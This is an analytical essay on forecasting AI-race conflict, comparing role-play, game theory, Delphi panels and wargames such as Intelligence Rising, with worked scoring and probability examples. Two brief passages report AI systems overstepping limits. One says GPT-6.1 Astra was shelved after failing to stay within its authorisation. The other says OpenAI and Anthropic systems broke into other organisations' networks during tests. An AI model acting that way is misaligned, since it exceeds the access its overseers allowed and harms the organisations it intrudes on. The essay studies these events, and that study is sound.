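Few people would have predicted this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Scott Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50 per cent for game theorists, 40 per cent for role-play and 30 per cent for unaided novices.

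The averages come from 105 role-plays, but groups that act out the same dispute from the same description are not independent tests of the method, so it is safer to count conflicts. Role-play did better than the game theorists in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck only about once in 256 times ((½)⁸ ≈ 0.004), so role-play is probably the better method for disputes like these. The Euphrates dispute, the only one between states, is much less informative on its own. Nine of ten role-plays and six of eight game theorists got it right, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

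A single role-play was still wrong 38 per cent of the time. The most common decision across all the groups was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. This is a good reason to run the same crisis many times before drawing a conclusion from it, though designers of AI wargames have rarely been able to do so.

### Whether the test was fair

Green might have chosen disputes with surprising endings, which would put unaided judgement at a disadvantage. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, checked for this bias by separating easy conflicts from hard ones. Role-play reduced the errors of unaided judgement by 48 per cent in the three easiest conflicts and by 50 per cent in the three hardest, so its advantage did not depend on surprising endings. The check is reassuring but small, and Armstrong was not a neutral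 judge, since he and his colleagues had collected much of the role-play data. Green accepts that eight conflicts are few and that he cannot show they are representative.

Green dropped one conflict, which concerned a drug company's board. It was the only one in which the game theorists beat the role-players, by 84 per cent to 76. Armstrong had argued for leaving it out because nobody played the consumers or the regulator, so opposing parties never interacted. That reason is sensible, but he gave it after seeing the results. Including the conflict raises the game theorists' average across nine conflicts to about 37 per cent and leaves role-play at about 63, so the main conclusion still holds.

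Green disguised the conflicts so that people couldn't predict the outcome from memory, and he excluded predictions from anyone who correctly identified a conflict. But the disguises also stopped experts from using what they knew about the parties. A specialist on the Chinese leadership would draw on how the same people had behaved in earlier crises. Green's experts knew about strategy in general but had no special knowledge of nursing or Dutch arts funding. His results therefore don't show that students playing the roles would predict better than a good country specialist.

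These results may not be a test of game theory. The game theorists spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict in the first study, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. Five economics students rated the experts' explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Armstrong replied that the design had favoured the experts in other ways, since they had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. Experts who had more experience or took longer were no more accurate.

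For AI, the most important objection is that participants chose from a list. Green compiled most of the lists after the conflicts had ended, and the options always included the real decision or something close to it. Officials in an AI crisis could not be sure that the options they were considering included what would actually happen. As Schelling pointed out, nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Green partly answers this objection by having five people rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast, so that options close to the real decision earned some credit. Role-play averaged 6.6, the game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1. But the raters were judging options from the same lists. Green called for tests on unresolved conflicts, where the researcher would not know the outcome.

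### Thinking about a role and acting it out

Having one person imagine each party's position would take much less effort than having a group act out the roles. Green and Armstrong (2009) tested this approach in *Role thinking*, using nine conflicts. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to imagine themselves in the parties' positions and predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent expected by chance. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time.

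This finding casts doubt on some expert surveys. A panellist who estimates what Beijing would do after an American breakthrough is doing much the same thing as these students. So are the players in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises when they discuss China's next move with nobody playing China. Those players may still be good at predicting what American officials would recommend, because they play those roles.

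It isn't clear which part of acting out a conflict helps. Role-players have to respond to people who want something different, and that may reveal which positions are too damaging to hold. But they also work in groups, so discussion alone could explain some of the improvement. Researchers could test this by having groups discuss a conflict for the same length of time without taking roles.

The advantage also may not carry over to an AI race. Green's players knew roughly what a pay rise or a strike was worth and had only one decision to make. In a game about artificial general intelligence, players have to imagine the technology before they can judge what a government would risk for it, and a mistake in one turn affects every later turn.

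### How forecasters keep score

Green could count a prediction as right or wrong because each group named one decision. Most expert panels give probabilities, which need a different measure. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Over *N* questions, it is

(1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

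where *p* is the forecast and *o* the outcome. Zero is perfect, one is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Armstrong describes a 1980s negotiation between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley over royalties from a journal. Unaided judgement gave a 12 per cent chance that the contract would be cancelled, while role-play gave 42 per cent. The contract was cancelled. The squared error was (0.12 − 1)² ≈ 0.77 for unaided judgement and (0.42 − 1)² ≈ 0.34 for role-play. Role-play did much better, although both did worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have. If the parties had reached an agreement, the errors would have been about 0.01 and 0.18, and unaided judgement would have looked better.

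One question therefore says little about a forecaster, but over many questions the score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is *t*, the expected score is

*t*(1 − *t*) + (*p* − *t*)².

The first part is luck that no forecaster can remove. The second is smallest when *p* equals *t*, so forecasters who want a good score should report what they believe. Delphi panels on AI risk have no such incentive unless someone eventually scores their forecasts.

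### The record of expert judgement

Delphi has a fairly good record against the obvious alternatives. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared it with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi panels beat a simple average of judgements from people who had not interacted in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won five, lost one and tied two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. These results undermine Sackman's advice to abandon the method, but many of the experiments used students and factual questions, as Dalkey's had. They support using Delphi to pool what people know, but don't show that people know how a government would respond to a stolen AI model.

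Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, their forecasts were little better than giving every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Experts who drew on many different ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Experts of the second kind may be easy to find in a debate about AI, where people often reason from a single belief about how fast the technology will improve. A panel's organisers could at least record how each member reasons and compare the two groups' accuracy once the outcomes are known.

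The statistical rules that beat Tetlock's experts are of little use for forecasting war over AI. They extrapolate from past events, and because no such war has occurred, they would predict that none will. That forecast would score very well every year until a war broke out.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting a record of forecasts about AI since 2022, starting with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to an institute summary, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting) and 89 experts went through four stages between June and October 2022. Participants gave probabilities for future events, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists 38 of the 172 questions as resolved, on subjects including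 nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall on these questions.

Specialist knowledge gave no overall advantage on questions that resolved within about three years, but specialists and non-specialists could both have forecast poorly. The questions about long-term catastrophe that motivated the tournament are still unresolved. The Institute wanted to know whether people who forecast accurately in the short term tend to hold particular views of the long-term danger. Even if they do, someone who is good at forecasting solar power could be wrong about war.

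Rare events are especially hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent crises a 1 per cent chance of ending in an armed attack, and another gives each a 5 per cent chance. If no attack happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025, which look almost the same. The MIT Delphi panel's forecast is hard to score for a similar reason. The panel put the chance of a race catastrophe by September 2030 at 16.6 per cent, which is about 3.6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. Both worried and relaxed experts would therefore expect no catastrophe in the first year.

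### A panel that expected slower progress

The Institute now also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions in waves. Its questions about technology resolve quickly, and early signs suggest the experts have been too cautious. One wave asked how well the best model would do on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent results suggest the median expert "is substantially underestimating" progress.

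The panellists disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's white paper, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Some panellists must have expected much faster progress than the median forecast. But most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Those warnings aren't shown to be right if the median is too low, because progress could fall between the two.

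More forecasts can soon be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked about the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert expected the length to rise from 1.5 hours at the time of the survey to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a 50 per cent chance that it would reach eight hours by the end of 2030. The superforecasters' median year for reaching eight hours was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

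Experts who misjudge progress on AI benchmarks may still predict correctly how governments will behave, so these results do not mean that the panel would also underestimate the risk of war. But such errors can distort estimates of when a crisis might come. A panel that assumes no state will be close to AGI before 2040 will give a low chance of sabotage before 2030. If progress is faster, that estimate will be too low even if the panel's views on politics are perfect.

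Scoring a forecast also requires readers to understand the question the experts answered. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) first presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. The Institute had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had developed most nearly as in a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. An expert could give that answer while being sure that those colleagues would be wrong. No one had forecast the probability of rapid progress, so it could not have been scored. The Institute corrected the wording after a commenter noticed the error.

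### Intelligence Rising after 2024

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, but by 2024 they thought the game's pace had been surprisingly accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that they were unprepared at a gut level when rapid progress arrived in a product with little warning, and that they still find it hard to accept what continued progress at the game's pace would mean. The Institute's finding about its experts is consistent with this.

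The game seems to have done better than the panel on speed, but not because of role-play. The designers put most of the speed into the technology tree before play began. Their own median guess was too slow, much like the experts'. The game's exaggerated speed came close to the truth, but that is no reason to trust its other features, such as how often the side in second place attacks.

Players' decisions just before deployment are a result of play, so they are better candidates for checking against real outcomes. No team in the 43 games delayed the deployment of radically transformative AI over safety. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

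This only appears to contradict the game, because OpenAI was making a different decision. In the game, deploying radically transformative AI ends the race, and a team that waits can lose everything to a rival that deploys first. GPT-6.1 Astra was one model in a series, and OpenAI could keep working on it or replace it while still selling earlier models.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe today and a 95 per cent chance after some months of more work, and that an unsafe release is worth nothing. In the game, a rival might have a 40 per cent chance of deploying first during those months. Waiting then wins 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 per cent of the time, while deploying now wins 80 per cent. A company with an ordinary product might lose only 5 per cent of the product's value by waiting. It would then keep 0.95 × 0.95, or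 about 90 per cent of the value on average, compared with 80 per cent if it released immediately. The same team with the same safety tests should therefore deploy in the first case and wait in the second.

A fairer comparison is with the teams in Intelligence Rising that paused earlier, before anyone was close to winning. The facilitators thought such pauses were perhaps less realistic than other parts of the game. The shelved release suggests they may have been a little too pessimistic about companies at that stage, although postponing a public release is a much smaller step than stopping development. The shelved release provides no evidence about what OpenAI would do if it believed a Chinese company was a month from AGI.

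On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced talks with China on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In the game Intelligence Rising, teams usually began serious negotiations only when somebody was close to deployment, and most of their agreements were weak. The dialogue is not yet evidence for or against the game, because the governments have only agreed to talk, whereas the game's findings concern agreements to slow down or share the technology, and whether the parties keep them.

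Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing before any crisis. They later got something like it, but they had been stating a preference rather than predicting what governments would do. Nor did the idea require a game about AI, since Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963.

### The Chinese ship

Some people may see a much more dramatic match in an episode from the spring of 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, describes a false intelligence report, written with the help of a language model, that nearly led American forces to intercept a Chinese ship. Biddle says the incident could have led to human extinction. The account is worth verifying before anyone uses it as evidence about escalation.

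Biddle relies on Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which CNN published ten days earlier. According to that story, the intelligence report circulated during the American war with Iran and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the chatbot's answer into a standard intelligence report. Officials examined the report more closely shortly before the operation was due to begin and discovered how the analyst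 had produced it.

All of CNN's sources for the incident are anonymous. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The remark that the report "almost started a war" comes from one person. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. Neither the Pentagon nor the regional command where the intelligence originated answered CNN's questions, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* also found no official statement from either.

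Many other outlets carried the story, but those that cite CNN add no independent confirmation. A reader who saw it in several newspapers could easily assume that each had checked it. Retelling can also make the evidence look stronger. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, while the more careful account attributes each to only two.

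The episode is best treated as a serious but officially unconfirmed report of a near miss. If accurate, it shows that AI can introduce a false belief into a military decision during a crisis, and that a person can still catch the error, in this case very late. It doesn't show that war was likely. Nobody boarded the ship, so we don't know how China would have reacted, and states have had much more violent incidents at sea without going to war.

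The link to an AI race is also indirect. The crisis was about Iran and nuclear weapons, and no one was trying to stop a rival's AI programme. Ynet notes that the American military is adopting AI quickly in part because it fears falling behind China, so competition may have made such an error more likely. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that this analyst turned to a chatbot for that reason. In the closest match among the games, some players in CSIS's experiment worried that automated warning systems might misread the other side's actions. They raised this concern in discussion and did not estimate how often it would happen, so one reported case cannot prove them right or wrong.

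### Hits chosen afterwards

With enough games and enough news, some matches will occur by chance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, from cyber espionage to disruptive elections. Even if the game had no predictive value, each pattern might have a 30 per cent chance of resembling some event in the next two years. If the patterns were independent, there would then be a 75 per cent chance of three or more matches. An article that reported only the matches would make the game look predictive.

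Stories about successful role-plays are often weak evidence that the method works. In the late 1990s, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival managers would behave in a new market. They ignored the result because it differed so much from what they believed, and one of them later told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future". It may have, but Green heard about it because it was memorable, and companies whose role-plays were wrong have less reason to tell a researcher. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* cites a role-play by senior American officers during the Vietnam War, which suggested that not bombing North Vietnam would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The United States bombed anyway and failed, which is consistent with the role-play's result, but nobody can observe how the war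 would have gone without bombing.

Intelligence Rising's record looks worse when its misses are counted. AI systems in the game do not act until a team deploys them. In 2026, as Biddle notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their systems had unexpectedly broken into other organisations' networks during tests. A government could mistake such a break-in for an attack by a rival company or state, and the game's rules do not allow for that. The designers had also underestimated small start-ups.

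With little extra work, designers could produce a record of forecasts worth scoring. After a set of games, and before looking at the news, they would write down what they expect, with a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether it happened. For example, they might give a 20 per cent chance that the American government takes a controlling stake in a leading AI company by the end of 2028. They would have to explain how they derived the probability from the games, since it can't simply be the share of games in which the event happened. People who had not seen the games would forecast the same events, and someone outside both groups would judge whether they happened. If the designers' Brier scores were no better than the other forecasters' after several years and a few dozen questions, the games would have added little to what informed people already expected.

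## One escalation question put to a panel and to a game

A panel's estimates and a game's results can seem to contradict each other when researchers have used the two methods to study different questions. The example here is whether a state will attack a rival's data centres within the next five years to stop its AI programme. All the estimates and game results are invented.

### Nine experts, two rounds

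Nine experts answer anonymously. In the first round they give 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 per cent. After reading a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they give 5, 5, 8, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 per cent. The median stays at 10 per cent, while the middle half of the estimates narrows from 5–30 per cent to 8–20 per cent. The mean falls from about 20 to 15 per cent, because the highest estimates came down a long way. An organiser would therefore report no change in the panel's view if they used only the median, but a less worried panel if they used only the mean.

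The answers could have moved closer together because the experts shared information or because they conformed. If the experts stayed in the same order, the four above the median came down by 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, so those furthest from the group moved the most, which fits both explanations. But the order is a guess, because two sorted lists don't show how each expert moved. Organisers can remove that doubt by publishing each anonymous panellist's two answers side by side.

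Written reasons help more. The expert who went from 40 to 25 per cent might explain that she had assumed the rival trained its models at one site, until another panellist pointed out that it has three, so a strike on one would delay it by only a few months. Others can check the number of sites, and it explains why her estimate fell. An expert who writes only that 60 per cent "looked high next to the others" gives no sign of having learned anything about data centres.

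Panellists can also think of a justification after they have changed their answers. To detect this, the organisers could ask a related question in both rounds, such as how long an attack would delay the rival, without giving feedback on the answers. A panellist who had learned from the information about the three sites should lower that estimate too, while one who was only following the group would have no reason to change it.

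*Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as panellists and records the reasons and revisions behind every estimate. An analyst can remove one piece of evidence and run the panel again to see whether the answer depended on it. This is impossible with human panellists, who can't unlearn a fact. But the method only shows what changes a model's estimate. The paper's main tests concern cybersecurity risks, where estimates can be checked against published benchmarks, and no such benchmark exists for a cabinet's decision to attack.

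How much the experts should learn from one another's numbers also depends on how independently they formed their views. Suppose six of the nine come from the same policy community and gave 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 per cent in the first round, while three outsiders gave 2, 5 and 10. The average of all nine is 20 per cent. If the six had all relied on the same few reports, it would be fairer to give the two groups equal weight, which lowers the average to about 17 per cent. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) makes a smaller correction of this kind in an example about a pump failing at a water station. The combined probability is below the plain average, apparently because experts in the same group gave similar answers, which led the method to weight the two groups more equally.

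### Twelve plays that start on the brink

Now suppose researchers run a free-play game twelve times. Each play begins with the rival about to deploy an AI system that both governments expect to be decisive. In five of the twelve plays (42 per cent), the state that is behind attacks the rival's data centres.

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 15 to 72 per cent. If the true rate were 15 per cent, five or more attacks in twelve plays would occur only about one time in forty, and if it were 72 per cent, five or fewer would be equally rare. The calculation assumes the plays were independent, and the interval would be wider if they shared a facilitator. It also covers only the attack rate among similar players in this game, and the rate for real governments could fall well outside it.

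The game's 42 per cent is about four times the panel's 10 per cent, but this doesn't show that the experts were complacent, because the players started at a point where the rival was already close to decisive AI. The experts had to consider everything that could happen in five years, including the possibility that the rival never gets that close.

Let *S* be the game's starting scenario and *A* an attack, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

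P(*A*) = P(*S*) × P(*A* | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*A* | not *S*).

Suppose the panel puts the chance of the scenario arising within five years at 20 per cent. The first term is then 0.20 × 0.42, or about 8 per cent. To reach the panel's 10 per cent, the second term must be a little under 2 points, which requires a 2 per cent chance of attack in the futures where the rival never gets so close. The two results are compatible on these numbers, though 2 per cent may be too low, because a worried government might prefer to strike while the data centres are still under construction.

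The game could have produced a result that conflicted with an expert's forecast. An expert who gives the attack a 10 per cent chance and the scenario a 20 per cent chance can't consistently believe that more than half of such scenarios end in an attack. If the players had attacked in ten of the twelve plays, applying that rate to the scenario would give a chance of attack of about 17 per cent by this route alone. The expert would then have to raise her overall estimate, decide that the scenario is less likely, or argue that players attack more readily than governments do. Twelve plays are too few to rule out such a conflict between game and forecast, because the top of the actual interval, 72 per cent, would give a 14 per cent chance of attack by this route.

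It is better to make this comparison separately for each expert, since a panel's medians may not describe any one person's beliefs. For example, an expert who gives the attack a 5 per cent chance and the scenario a 30 per cent chance is committed to at most a 17 per cent chance of attack if the scenario occurs. Her forecast is further from the game's result than the panel's medians suggest.

The panel also has to estimate the probability of the exact scenario the players faced. If the players' briefing says that talks have just collapsed, and the experts think this would be true only half the time, the scenario's probability halves to 10 per cent and its contribution falls to about 4 per cent. Designers add details like this to make a crisis vivid, but each one makes the scenario less likely.

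The experts and the game may also differ in what they count as an "attack". Suppose three of the five attacks were military strikes, one was a cyberattack that destroyed a cooling system, and one was sabotage by an employee. If the experts had only military strikes in mind, the comparable rate is three in twelve, or 25 per cent, and the contribution is 5 per cent.

Panels can produce conditional estimates too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6 per cent if nobody adds new safeguards, and at 7 per cent if governments and organisations make a pragmatic effort. The panel was not asked how likely that effort is. A reader who gave it a 40 per cent chance, and treated the two scenarios as the only possibilities, would put the overall chance of a catastrophe at 0.6 × 16.6 + 0.4 × 7, or about 13 per cent.

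The researchers kept the description of the safeguards short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. In a game, everyone starts from the same detailed situation, but a real crisis will differ from it. Neither problem has a complete solution, though a panel could ask its members to write down which policies they assumed.

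Even this arithmetic isn't yet possible with the published games about AI races, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often the runner-up attacked in Intelligence Rising.

### What each method costs and what it provides

The panel takes much less of the participants' time. If each of the nine experts spends an hour on each of the two rounds, the panel needs 18 hours. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, or roughly four and a half hours each. Twelve games of that length with ten players would take 540 player-hours, not counting the facilitators' time. Starting on the brink would let the players skip the early turns. If that cut each game to an hour and a half, the total would be 180 hours, still ten times as much as the panel. But the researchers would learn nothing about how the rival got to the brink or whether anyone could have prevented it.

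More elaborate games take far more time and effort. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that full-scale wargames can last longer than a week and take months, or even more than a year, to plan. An extra question also adds little work to a panel, whereas a new scenario needs a new set of plays. But panels are also slow. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* lists the time they take as a drawback, and the MIT panel's three rounds ran from September to November, too slow for a government that has a week to respond to a crisis.

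Organisers can offer participants co-authorship or training instead of money. The MIT study lists more than 180 people outside its core team as co-authors, and many of them had served on the panel. Clients paid for about half of the Intelligence Rising games, presumably because they valued the training. These arrangements save money but attract people who already care about AI risk.

The panel takes 18 hours of work and produces a probability, which an official can compare with those of other dangers when deciding how much to spend on protecting data centres. The game takes 540 hours and produces twelve sequences of moves, which are more useful for deciding what to protect. Suppose that in two of the five attacks, the attacker told the rival to evacuate its data centres and struck a few hours later so that nobody would die. Lin-Greenberg's drone experiment gives some reason to take this idea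 seriously, since players reacted much less strongly when no one had been killed. An official who reads about it might ask whether engineers could move a model to another site in those few hours, a question the panel's estimate of 10 per cent would not have prompted.

Both methods can hide disagreement. The panel's final list still includes the expert who ended at 40 per cent, but a reader who sees only the median and the middle half won't see her estimate. A game hides disagreement inside teams, because each team has to settle on one move. Suppose the state that is behind always has three players, the five teams that attacked were unanimous, and each of the other seven had one member who wanted to attack but lost the argument. Then 22 of the 36 players, or 61 per cent, favoured an attack, although most games had none. Researchers could find this out by asking every player to vote privately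 before the team decides.

The game is better than the panel at producing surprises, though twelve plays probably don't exhaust the possibilities. Two of the five attacks followed the evacuation plan, and the other three were an unannounced missile strike, the cyberattack and the employee's sabotage. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next attack would take a new form, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Here that is 3/5, or about 60 per cent. Five attacks are very few for this calculation, but it suggests that the researchers should keep playing if they want to find the main ways an attack could happen. A panellist may also think of something new, but she would have to write it in a comment, and no opponent would test whether it works.

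### A panel before the game and another after it

It makes sense to use both methods, because the panel does not produce moves and the game can't be used to estimate how likely its starting point is. NATO's wargaming handbook says wargaming should generally be combined with other methods. For the data-centre question, a first panel would choose the scenarios and estimate their probabilities. Players would then explore how each scenario might develop, and a second panel would judge how likely the resulting paths are.

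A scenario's probability limits how much it can add to the total probability of an attack, which helps the first panel choose scenarios. If the experts give a scenario a 1 per cent chance, it can add at most 1 percentage point, even if it would certainly lead to an attack. The researchers can therefore spend their time on likelier ones. According to the website OpAnalytics, a NATO study of future land operations cut a list of 142 technologies to 63 and then to 34, and used the results to build 12 imaginary systems for a seminar wargame. Researchers could shorten a long list of AI crises in a similar way. The risk is that they would cut the strange scenarios first, which are the ones a game is best at exploring. Letting the panellists with the most unusual estimates each save one scenario would help.

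The organisers can also test their ideas with little effort at this stage. Ojanen and colleagues discussed their questions with experts at a roundtable in Brussels before sending out their first questionnaire. Organisers can test scenarios with short decision games, in which players respond to a prompt and explain their choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these games take an hour or two and can help designers decide which scenarios deserve a longer game.

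The games should then concentrate on what the experts disagreed about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, for disputes that a Delphi panel can't resolve. Suppose a worried expert expects half of all governments in the brink scenario to attack, while a sceptic expects a tenth to do so. If both agree beforehand that the players are a fair substitute for a cabinet, and the plays are independent, the strength of the evidence from five attacks in twelve plays is

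(0.5⁵ × 0.5⁷) / (0.1⁵ × 0.9⁷) ≈ 51.

The result is about 51 times as likely if the worried expert is right as if the sceptic is, so the sceptic should change her mind considerably. She may instead reasonably refuse to accept the players as a substitute, but the researchers would want to know that before they recruit 120 people.

After the games, the second panel treats the players' moves as hypotheses. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recommends this approach. If an opponent in a game makes a surprising but advantageous move, analysts can look for signs of it in that country's doctrine or past behaviour, or ask a broader group of experts how likely it is. The article cites RAND's series of games about defending the Baltic states as an example of research that moved from an initial game to further study.

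For the evacuation plan, the second panel might estimate a 50 per cent chance that a government on the brink would draw up the plan, a 40 per cent chance that its military would then think it feasible, and a 30 per cent chance that its leaders would then approve it. Multiplying these gives 6 per cent, whereas the players carried out the plan in two of twelve plays, or 17 per cent. With so few plays, the gap could be due to chance. It could also mean that three players at a table skipped the feasibility step, since no general had to tell them whether the plan would work. The researchers could test this second explanation by adding a military adviser to half of the next plays.

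If the scenario has a 20 per cent chance of happening, this path adds about 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk of an attack. The panel can add up the risks from different paths as long as the paths don't overlap. The total will probably be too low, because it leaves out every path that neither the players nor the experts thought of.

Published studies have combined the methods in simpler ways. Lin-Greenberg followed his games with a survey of officers, and Reddie and Goldblum compared an online game with a survey experiment. CSIS's *The Coming Storm*, which draws on the war in Ukraine, introduces a series that combines surveys and natural experiments with crisis simulations and wargames. Most participants felt a "natural pull to escalate" in each scenario, though they expected to gain little by it. The series uses statistics to examine how players made their decisions. Researchers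 would still need to estimate how likely the scenarios are before turning such a finding into a forecast.

The closest example for an AI race is the Intelligence Rising study, which followed its games with a structured elicitation, but the experts were the game's three facilitators. Alexander Saeri, who led the elicitation, is also the first author of the MIT Delphi study. One of the Delphi study's many co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where Shahar Avin, one of the game's creators, has also held a post.

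Saeri facilitated none of the games, and hundreds of other people supplied the Delphi ratings, so the overlap is no reason to dismiss either study. But both drew on a fairly small community that worries about AI races, so agreement between them that races are dangerous would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. A study that combined the methods could partly avoid this problem by choosing a second panel of people who had neither played nor facilitated the games, including some experienced forecasters and specialists on the rival's government.
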